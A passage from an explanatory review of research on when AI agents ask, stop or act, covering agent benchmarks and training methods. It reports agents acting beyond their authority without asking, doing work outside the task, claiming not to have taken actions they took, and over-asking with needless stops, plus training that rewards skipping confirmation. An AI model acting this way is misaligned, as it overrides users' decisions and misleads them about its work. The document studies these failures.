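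Written rules helped a great deal. When Pochampally gave three of the models cases that an explicit policy settled, they scored 97% to 100%, averaged over the cases where they should act and those where they should ask. A user can therefore help an agent by stating a limit, such as "you can put down up to £200". But these cases were short, and Summer Yue's explicit instruction to OpenClaw failed during a long job, apparently because the model no longer had it.

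### Noticing a reason to stop

Sometimes the request is clear and the reason to stop only turns up during the work, as the deposit does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested this along with problems that are visible from the start. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. In one version the agent should act, and in the other a single change means that it should refuse or ask. The changes cover eight scenarios:

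- The request leaves out a necessary detail.
- The request is ambiguous.
- Its conditions contradict each other.
- The action has high stakes.
- The agent lacks a suitable tool.
- A tool fails.
- The evidence conflicts.
- A new risk emerges partway through.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at stopping than at acting. AI companies have since released stronger models, but among the models tested, newer versions were not always better. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

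Agents often found the relevant evidence but failed to respond to it. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the information. Agents did best when they lacked a suitable tool, with 67% of pairs correct, and worst when the evidence conflicted, with 28%. An agent with two conflicting records can pick one and carry on, which is harder to do when the tool it needs is missing.

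Liu and colleagues also looked at how agents behaved when they should have stopped. In 19.7% of runs, they went ahead without mentioning the problem. In 17.8%, they took no forbidden action but never clearly refused or asked a question, which leaves the user in the same position as a progress report that ends the turn without saying so. In 2.6%, they acted and then claimed they hadn't. Seven models, told to cancel a flight and rebook, pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after cancelling the flight, when it was too late for a question to help.

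Asking and refusing count equally as success here. An agent that responded to the deposit by saying "I can't complete this booking" would do as well as one that offered the user a choice between two venues.

### What agents ask about

Agents that do ask often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play 44 users, such as retired people on modest incomes and managers with a deadline. These simulated users reworded 74 web tasks, sometimes leaving out a requirement or adding a condition. The agent saw only the new wording and could ask up to five questions. On average across nine models, the share of the original requirements met fell from 69% to 44%.

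The models differed widely in how often they asked. Information tasks involved finding and comparing things online, and action tasks involved steps such as sending a message or making a booking.

| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Questions in total | Questions about something the user had left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
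| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

Of the 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither. The users left out more requirements on information tasks, where most models asked hardly any questions.

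This is poor repair. An agent that asks for something already in the request hasn't first checked the information it has, and it makes the user repeat it. The 53% overstates the failure, however, because some of those questions were confirmations, and a user may want to confirm a detail they have already given. When users had asked to review an action first, agents asked a question in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm. The low share of questions about missing requirements is harder to justify.

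Even when the agent asked about a requirement the user had omitted, it often failed to meet that requirement. It succeeded in only 10 of 33 cases on information tasks, but in 14 of 20 on action tasks.

Li and colleagues also made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. It asked 2.4 questions per run and took 9.5 more steps, but completed no more of the reworded tasks. On action tasks where the agent had the full original instruction, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%. The simulated users caused much of this decline by answering with new conditions, such as a year for which the website had no data. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task. Real people are less likely to invent conditions for their own tasks, so the result is weak evidence against asking questions in general, but better evidence against requiring one at the start of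 every task.

On AuthorizationBench, by contrast, agents that asked did better, but the two benchmarks measure different things. An agent that asks "may I delete these?" and hears "no" knows enough to stay within its authority, while an agent that is missing a requirement gains nothing from asking unless its question happens to be about that requirement.

The checker in PersonaCUABench also penalised some agents for stopping when the user had told them to. Reworded requests scored lower than the originals in 1,230 runs. In 11.2% of these, the user had asked for a draft or a review first, and the agent had stopped as asked. In one task, an older user wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent drafted an offer for $1,800 and explained that it hadn't sent it, but the checker gave the run no credit. The simulated user rated that run 2 out of 5, but gave 5 out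 of 5 to another model that had also stopped before sending. A developer who compares agents by completed tasks would rank both below an agent that ignored the user and sent the offer.

### Questions and interruptions in real use

Benchmarks can't show how often these situations arise. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to log their work with coding agents in public. They report these figures for Claude Code:

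- It stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.
- Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.
- Users pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents' ability to work alone may be growing faster than their sense of when to ask for help, so users have to compensate. The figures are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. Asking a question also wouldn't have prevented every failure. In one session, a user clearly asked for an update to a README file, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and sent the same request again word for word.

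The median turn lasted about 20 seconds. A correction that soon wastes little work, so much of the 46% may be ordinary repair. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and a misunderstanding in a turn that long wastes far more. A breakdown of pushback by turn length would be more informative than the average.

Users were especially likely to interrupt when the agent moved from planning to acting. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to leave planning mode, though that step makes up only 0.1% of its tool calls overall. This moment is close to a transition-relevance place, since the plan is complete and the agent hasn't changed anything yet. Claude Code presents plans for approval, so some of these interruptions may be users rejecting a plan, in which case the agent had stopped in the right place.

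Baumann and colleagues report that Anthropic's own study of Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* by McCain and colleagues, found a much higher share of turns in which the agent stops itself than they did, which surprised them. Baumann and colleagues' sample may explain some of the difference, because it consists of early adopters working on open-source projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The definition of a stop could also matter. Their example is a call to Claude Code's question tool, and a count based on that tool alone would miss questions the agent asked in an ordinary closing message. It is therefore unsettled whether Claude Code stops itself more or less often than users stop it.

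### What people complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for accounts of delegated work going wrong. They used a language model to sort 6,623 reported failures into 23 categories. Two of these closely match under-asking and over-asking: under-escalation, where agents took consequential steps without checking (276 reports), and over-escalation, where agents asked for permission or input they didn't need (81 reports). Another 498 reports were of agents doing work outside the task.

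By this count, people complain more than three times as often about missing questions as about needless ones. But complaints are a bad measure of how often either happens. Mittal and colleagues point out that people tend to post about experiences that are unusual, frustrating or consequential. Few people would post about a question that took five seconds to answer, even if they got ten a day, so the count probably leaves out most needless stops.

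There is also a bias in the other direction, because a user sees every needless question but may never find out that an agent deleted a file without asking. In one survey, 73 experienced users rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice.

The survey also found no relation between the share of people who had experienced a failure and how often Reddit users reported it. Between 14 and 17 people assessed each category of failure after reading a concrete example. Of the 16 who assessed excessive flattery and apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure of their own. Over-asking could easily be another common nuisance that people soon forget.

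### Learning how one person wants to be consulted

People also differ in how much they want to be asked. A user might be glad for an agent to arrange work meetings on its own but want to see every message to family before it is sent. The same user might change their mind about the meetings after one goes wrong.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether agents can learn such preferences from experience. They based four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, changing the names so that a model couldn't rely on having read about the shows. Each user has 14 preferences, such as tone, how much the agent explains and how far it acts alone, and each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life. In 99 sessions over four fictional months, the users never name their settings and only react when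 the agent gets something right or wrong. Five events per user also change a setting, for example when an agent's action has a bad result and the user becomes more cautious.

The researchers tried four memory systems with four language models. Three of the systems search past sessions for relevant passages, and agents using them were no better at choosing the right setting than agents with no memory. The fourth, which keeps notes in files, improved the agents' choices, but they then applied preferences where they didn't belong, as if a rule about work also covered family. Even with the correct preference available, agents had difficulty departing from their habits.

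Four characters from television comedies are a narrow sample, and several of the preferences have nothing to do with being consulted. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely on an agent to infer a user's wishes from hints. A user who says "always ask before you pay for anything personal" gives the agent a rule that states when it applies, and the DelegationBench results suggest that models follow clear rules well when they can see them. An agent could also ask once, after the first deposit, whether to handle the next one the same way, which could avoid many later questions.

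### What a test of conversational norms would measure

In these tests, agents err more often by acting without asking than by asking unnecessarily, at least when the decision depends on authority. None of the tests gives a rate for everyday use, and researchers have studied unnecessary asking much less. Most of the tests score whether an agent had permission or was missing a fact. Very few score when the agent asked, how it phrased the question, or what it did with the reply.

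Pochampally went furthest on the last of these. Whenever a model ended a task with a question, the reply was "Yes, go ahead with that action." This fully answered 120 of the 227 questions, and the models then went ahead in all but three of those cases. A plain yes doesn't settle the other 107, which offered an alternative, asked about timing, or mixed a request for permission with a request for information. Even so, the models went ahead after 65% of the questions that offered an alternative. If an agent asks "shall I book the first venue, or the one without a deposit?" and the user types "yes", it should ask again, and a test should mark it down if it pays the deposit instead.

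A fuller test could use the venue booking and change one thing at a time. The design below is inferred from the research on conversation, and none of these teams has proposed it.

| What the tester changes | In the venue example | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decision it is | A restaurant asks which of two similar rooms to reserve, or a colleague asks the user whether partners can come | Whether the agent settles the first and leaves the second to the user |
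| When the agent learns of the problem | The deposit appears at the first venue of six, or at the last | Whether it asks before paying and keeps comparing venues while it waits |
| What is unclear | The calendar shows which Friday the user means, or it shows nothing | Whether it looks first, then offers a specific date |
| What the user replies | "Yes", "no", "how much is it?", a message about Monday's meeting, or nothing | Whether it pays only after an answer that settles the matter, and still finds a venue after a "no" |
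| How many decisions are open | One dinner, or ten | How often it interrupts, and whether it groups questions that can wait |

The test should separately score how the agent phrases its question. The tester could check whether the question mentions that the money is non-refundable, and whether the user can refuse in a few words without losing the dinner. The test should count a stop the user asked for as a success. It should also account for the user's time, so that an agent can't score well by asking about trivial details such as the shape of the table.

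Real people would have to take part, at least in a sample of runs. Simulated users reply every time and may make up details, while people get distracted, approve things without reading them and go into meetings. People can also say better which decisions were theirs to make. The students in DelegationBench often disagreed about whether an agent should act, perhaps because they were judging for imaginary users.

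Conversation analysts would rather look at what the user does next than ask for a rating. Researchers could do the same with logs like those in SWE-chat by looking for reproaches. When an agent asks a question, the user might answer it or write something like "just do it". When an agent acts without asking, the user might carry on or write "I didn't ask you to do that". Researchers could compare over-asking with under-asking more fairly by counting both kinds of reproach in the same sessions than by using Reddit posts, though they would still miss actions that users never noticed.

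## Whether training teaches or erodes these norms

In most of those tests, agents erred more often by acting than by asking, and their training may explain why. A model is trained in stages, learning first to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, then to produce replies that raters prefer, and, increasingly, to complete tasks with tools. Each stage gives the model different evidence about where a turn should end.

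### Pretraining text and chat formats

Pretraining text includes a lot of dialogue, from novels and plays to interviews and forum threads. A model can learn from it that questions get answers and that people who decline an invitation usually give a reason. But in most of this dialogue, writers and editors have left out the restarts, overlaps and half-second silences that conversation analysts transcribe.

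Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEXGEN*, had to put some of this back. They used written dialogues to create training data for voice assistants that can listen and speak at once. A language model first made the text sound spoken, turning a tidy sentence about explaining insurance terms into "Yeah, I, I use it mostly to, you know, explain insurance stuff". Fillers make up 3.50% of the user's words after conversion, compared with 3.88% of the words in Switchboard, a large collection of recorded telephone calls.

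The written dialogues also didn't show where a listener could have come in, so Kim and colleagues recruited 248 people to identify those points. Participants read each utterance one piece at a time, so that later text couldn't influence their judgment, and chose whether the assistant should keep listening, give a brief acknowledgment or take the floor. They wanted more acknowledgments in cooperative settings such as tutoring, and more floor-taking in competitive ones such as negotiation.

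An agent that types has little use for fillers, but training on tidied text may still harm it, because an editor would shorten a reluctant "well... okay" to "okay". A model trained on few reluctant acceptances could be slow to recognize one from a user who has doubts about the deposit.

The chat format removes more. To turn a text predictor into an assistant, developers arrange example conversations as a list of messages, each labelled with its sender and closed with an end-of-turn marker. The model learns to produce that marker when its own message is complete, and the software then stops it and waits. Several things that happen between people have no natural place in such a list:

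| Between people | In a basic chat format | In the venue example |
|---|---|---|
| A listener comes in before the speaker has finished | The user's message always follows a complete message from the agent | "Stop", typed during the search, appears after it |
| Nobody answers for a while | The next message looks the same after a second or a day | An hour without a reply about the deposit leaves no trace |
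| Someone breaks off an action halfway | Each action appears with its result | The model seldom sees a payment that somebody abandoned |

Developers can describe any of these in text, for example with timestamps or a note that the user interrupted. The model then depends on the software to describe the silence correctly, but the software sometimes gets it wrong, as when Cursor falsely reported skipped questions.

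Strict alternation is useful for teaching the agent that the user's turn follows its own, but it doesn't teach the agent when to end its turn. What the agent learns about that depends on the training examples. If nearly every assistant message is a complete answer, the model learns that a turn should be a complete answer. If some messages stop to ask a necessary question, it can learn to do that too.

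### Grounding acts under preference training

The best-known evidence that training reduces asking comes from Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023). *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* covers three kinds of grounding acts, which are utterances that check or show mutual understanding. A clarifying question clears up something already said, an acknowledgment such as "I see" shows understanding, and a follow-up question asks for more about something the asker has understood. Putting "OK" in front of a question can help show whether it is a clarifying or a follow-up question. "OK, do you mean this Friday?" sounds odd, so "Do you mean this Friday?" is probably a clarifying question.

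They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. For each message from the human supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified the human and generated messages. On average, the generated messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act.

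These are the figures for emotional support:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 told to use grounding acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| Acknowledgment only | 12.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% | 1.2% |

The last column shows why frequency is a poor target. With the extra instruction, GPT-3.5 asked 50% more follow-up questions than the human supporters, but it still agreed poorly with them about where to ask. Agreement between people was also imperfect, averaging about 0.375 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

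To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, had no clear effect on its agreement with people. Only 11.83% of those examples contained a question from the assistant.

The next stage was preference training, which is unrelated to preferred responses in conversation. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the model more likely to produce the better one. The longer this training continued, the less the model agreed with people about when to use each grounding act. The correlation between agreement and training time was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgments.

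Those correlations don't show that the model used grounding acts less often. In the trained Mistral model, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but acknowledgments rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and clarifying questions stayed below 1%. The ten checkpoints also came from a single run, so they are not independent measurements. The researchers found a more general decline in a set of Llama models that another team had trained on human preferences. The frequency of grounding acts fell by an average of 12.1% after DPO and 7.0% after an older reinforcement method, while agreement fell by about 40% with both.

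Preference training probably discourages clarifying questions because a rater usually sees only one request and two possible replies. If the request is to suggest a restaurant for Friday, one reply might ask "This Friday or next?" while the other confidently names a place with a table free this Friday. The question doesn't give the rater a recommendation yet, and the rater never sees the later turn in which it would have prevented a mistake. In the preference data used for Mistral, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

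That gap is consistent with the explanation, but it is modest, and the count includes empty questions such as "Would you like to know more?" The preferences in that dataset came from an AI model, so they are only indirect evidence of what people like.

The study is less informative about agents than its frequent citation suggests. Its models date from 2023 and could not take actions. A supporter who asks "Are you happy about the new position?" is showing interest rather than seeking permission to act. The results make it plausible that judging single replies discourages questions in general, but they don't show that this kind of judging teaches a model to pay deposits without asking.

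More recent work suggests that the choice of pairs matters more than the method. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also used DPO, but in its pairs the preferred conversation included a clarifying question and completed the task, while the rejected one left the question out and failed. The model's success on simulated booking tasks rose from 25.6% to 45.7%. Preference training can teach models to ask clarifying questions, which single-reply comparisons discourage, when raters see how the conversation turns out.

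### Training recipes and model families

If training has this much influence, two models built on the same base could behave quite differently in conversation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026). They had one model reply to a post from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and then had a second model reply to both. They generated 940,000 exchanges with 11 models from four families, and another 1.6 million with four versions of one Llama model that differed only in their later training.

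Zhang and colleagues used lists of telltale words to detect hedging, challenges and repair, and compared the results with another language model's judgments. Agreement on hedging was 0.70 in the comparison between model families and 0.38 among the Llama versions. Agreement on challenges and repair was 0.05 or less, hardly better than chance, so the researchers base their main conclusion on hedging alone.

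The largest effect appeared in a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It hedged in 34% of its replies when the first reply came from the same version, and in 16% when it came from a version trained with a different recipe, called Tülu. The difference of 18.22 percentage points was larger than any hedging gap between model families in a matched set of four models.

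Two of the Llama versions in the same experiment share most of the Tülu training recipe, but one has an extra stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their hedging rates never differed by more than two points with the same partner. Meta's own version of the same base model hedged between 11 and 20 points more often than the Tülu version without the extra stage. In this experiment, changing the whole recipe therefore affected hedging much more than adding the reinforcement stage did.

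The claim that recipe matters more than family is less certain when models answer the post alone. In that setting, models from one family with different recipes differed by up to 76.5 points when the researchers counted hedges anywhere in the reply. When they counted only the final paragraph, the difference was at most 19.5 points, smaller than the largest gap they report between families, 23.4. A recipe also combines the training method, the data and the output format, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

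Hedging is not the same as asking a question, and no user is waiting for a forum reply. For agents, the study mainly gives developers a reason to measure, after every change to a model's training, when the model stops, rather than assume that it will behave like related models.

### Rewards for finished tasks

Developers train models to use tools largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns about asking the user questions depends on whether asking can raise the score.

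Suppose an attempt at the venue booking earns 1 if the agent books the right Friday and 0 otherwise. Let *q* be the chance that a guess about the date is right, *a* the chance that somebody answers a question, *s* the chance of success with the answer, and *c* the amount that asking takes off the score. If an unanswered question ends the attempt, the average scores are:

guessing = *q*

asking = *a* × *s* − *c*

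When the training environment has no user, *a* is zero and asking can never earn anything. A guess with a 1% chance of being right is still worth more. The table uses invented values of 0.9 for *s* and 0.05 for *c*:

| Training environment | Chance a guess is right | Score for guessing | Score for asking | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user | 10% | 0.10 | −0.05 | Guess |
| User always answers | 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 | Ask |
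| User answers half the time | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | Guess |
| User always answers | 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 | Guess |

The third result changes if the agent is allowed to use its guess when nobody replies. Asking then has an average reward of 0.65, which is higher than for guessing without asking. Asking first and then guessing is a sensible policy for the date, as long as the agent can still correct a wrong guess.

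Asking permission is harder to teach this way. Suppose the program checks only that a booking exists at the best venue. An agent that pays the deposit at once scores 1, while an agent that asks, hears "yes" and then pays scores 0.95. Checking whether the user wanted the deposit paid wouldn't necessarily help, because if 3% of the simulated users would have refused, paying without asking still scores 0.97 on average. The score has to depend on whether the yes came before the payment. Some users also have to refuse, or the model could learn to ask and ignore the answer.

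In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training of this kind made a model less likely to wait for a user's confirmation. They trained a small Qwen model on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The simulated user stated everything clearly, and the reward checked only the final state of the shop's database. They then tested the model with some of the user's sentences replaced by "[inaudible]". When the user's "yes" was replaced, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time, while the trained model went ahead 78% of the time.

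This is the most direct evidence that rewarding finished tasks can erode the norm of waiting for an answer. The simulated user had said yes, so the trained model was right to expect a yes, but it acted without receiving one. In adjacency-pair terms, it had started supplying the second half itself. The result comes from one small model and one set of tasks, and Bao and colleagues report it as a side effect in a study about something else. Larger models may behave differently, though the calculation above predicts the same shift for any model whose reward ignores confirmation.

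A second problem is that a final score gives little information about which step deserved it. GRPO, the standard method Bao and colleagues used, gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so a useful question about the date earns no more reward than repeating a failed search.

Their alternative has the agent write a short private note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and how the agent is trying to get it. Training then compares attempts whose notes describe the same situation. In their example, three attempts reach the point of booking a restaurant without knowing the day. Two ask and later succeed, while the third books without asking and fails, so the method gives the turn where it booked an extra penalty.

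On booking tasks where each sentence from the user had a 40% chance of getting lost, a small model trained this way succeeded 76.8% of the time, against 72.0% with GRPO. Writing the notes didn't help by itself; the gain came from using them to compare similar moments. But the reward still depended only on the outcome, so the method teaches an agent to collect the facts it needs but wouldn't teach it to make confirmations that don't affect the result.

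### Training that rewards questions

Researchers have also tried to reward the questions themselves. In an early example, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had a model question simulated people about everyday requests. The procedure ran as follows:

1. GPT-4 wrote an ideal answer to a request, knowing all about the person who made it. One such person was June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn.
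2. The model, which knew nothing about June, held ten short conversations with a second model playing her.
3. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable.
4. They trained the model on its own questions from that conversation, together with the answer it gave afterwards.

After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge. When other models played the people, the best rates were 65% and 62%, so part of the skill was specific to one simulated partner.

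When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on its questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions instead. Training can evidently lead a model to ask too many questions as well as too few. Their method also set the length of each practice conversation at random, between one and three exchanges, so the model learned what to ask but had little chance to learn whether to ask. *TO-GATE* (2025), a follow-up method, added a penalty for ineffective questions.

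SpeakRL is closer to the venue booking because its tasks include reserving restaurants, hotels and trains. Besides the DPO version, Acikgoz and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, using two rewards. The model earned one for marking its reasoning and its question in the required format, and the other when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the question relevant, specific and helpful. Neither reward depended on completing the booking.

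| Training | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 25.6% | 8.12 |
| Imitating example conversations | 28.8% | 7.32 |
| DPO on pairs with and without the question | 45.7% | 5.92 |
| Reinforcement (SpeakRL) | 46.2% | 5.82 |

Conversations became shorter even though the model was learning to ask questions, presumably because one good early question prevented several rounds of confusion later. The last two rows are too close to separate, so Acikgoz and colleagues have little basis for concluding that reinforcement works better than preference training. They also tested the model on the same collection of dialogues they had used to build the training data. The reward did nothing to discourage needless questions, and they acknowledge that this could lead a model to ask long or repetitive ones.

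Some evidence weighs against rewarding questions for how good they look. Deng and colleagues trained one version of an agent by rewarding questions for how much the answers revealed about the user's goal, and another by rewarding questions for their quality as judged by a language model. The two versions did equally well on retail tasks like those in training. On airline tasks, the judged version completed only 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the version rewarded for information and 14.3% for an agent that asked nothing. There were only 50 airline tasks, but a gap that wide suggests the judge was rewarding well-formed questions that didn't help. Training also reduced the number of questions asked by the version rewarded for information, from an average of 4.2 per task to 1.3.

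*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward, giving equal weight to information gained and a correct final answer. It also cites a method by Berant and colleagues that includes an adjustable penalty for asking. A developer could set that penalty high for a user who is in meetings all afternoon and low for one at the keyboard.

Making an agent ask more often is easy but doesn't achieve much. When Bao and colleagues added an instruction to warn agents that the customer's reply might be incomplete, the agents asked five times as often after a lost sentence, but success changed by less than two points in either direction. They also copied 150 conversations at moments when a useful detail seemed to have gone missing and continued each copy differently. Restoring the lost text raised the average score by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41%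 of that gain, while asking every time something was inaudible recovered only 12%.

The 41% is probably too high for details the booking depended on. Bao and colleagues later found that they had mislabelled some of the conversations, and in the 105 correctly labelled ones a single request recovered 25%. They also tried a small bonus for repair, but it changed nothing, partly because over a third of the bonuses in one version went to routine questions at the start of the conversation. An agent that opens every task by asking "Anything else I should know?" could earn the bonus without learning to notice a problem.

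### Simulated users who answer too readily

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, so nearly all of this training uses language models to play the user. Their instructions tend to make them very good at answering questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user has a precise intent and answers each clarifying question in one sentence. If its background material doesn't contain the answer, it must reply "That is irrelevant".

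*IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to question the user before starting a long research report, and its simulated user accepts up to nine rounds of questions. Real users might tolerate that many for a long report, but they would probably take over a smaller task, such as booking a team dinner, before answering them all.

A helpful simulator can also spoil the lesson about what to ask, which is why Deng and colleagues had theirs answer only specific questions.

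*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) measured how much simulated users differ from people. The study had 451 people play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same agent. On a combined index of similarity, different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

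The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and they tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they often quietly tried another approach where people would have objected. Agents completed more tasks with simulators than with people. The simulators were closest to people in handling clarification, where the best simulator scored 83.1 and people scored 88.0, and furthest from them in style.

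These faults could lead agents to ask too much or too little. A simulated user who always replies makes asking seem less of a burden than it is, which would encourage over-asking. One who provides every detail in the first message makes asking seem unnecessary. If the simulated user never reproaches the agent, training gives no signal that the agent made a decision that wasn't its to make. This is an inference, since Zhou and colleagues didn't train agents.

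Their participants were also an imperfect standard, because they were paid to act out written instructions and had no money or plans of their own at stake. Real customers may be vaguer, less patient and more upset by mistakes, in which case the index understates the gap.

Stronger models don't reliably simulate users more realistically. Fine-tuning didn't reliably help either. Four models that developers had fine-tuned to simulate users or behave in a more human way scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, and several general-purpose models did better. Using a language model to rate the agent afterwards has a similar weakness. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too generous, exceeding those of the people who had dealt with the agent by 18% of the scale.

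*MIMESIS* (2026) deliberately trains simulators to show 13 behaviours that recur in real conversations, including judging the work by criteria the user never mentioned, gradually changing the requirements, and failing to cooperate with requests for clarification. The simulator earns credit for showing a behaviour naturally and at a suitable point in a customer-support conversation, while staying consistent with the facts of the case.

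However, training with more difficult users doesn't necessarily produce better agents. Bao and colleagues trained models with users whose sentences were often lost and found no improvement beyond noise in how the models later handled such users. On the shop tasks, with 40% of sentences at risk of being lost, a model trained with these incomplete users succeeded 39.2% of the time, compared with 41.2% for one trained with clear users. Training with incomplete users helped only with the method that compares similar moments. Even then, the agent saw "[inaudible]" wherever something was missing, whereas a user who forgets to mention a budget gives no sign of the omission.

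For the deposit case, a training environment would need to include users who never answer, whom these studies mostly leave out. When the user doesn't answer, the agent should hold off on paying. If every other venue is full, it should end without a booking, which a reward for finished tasks would score as a failure.
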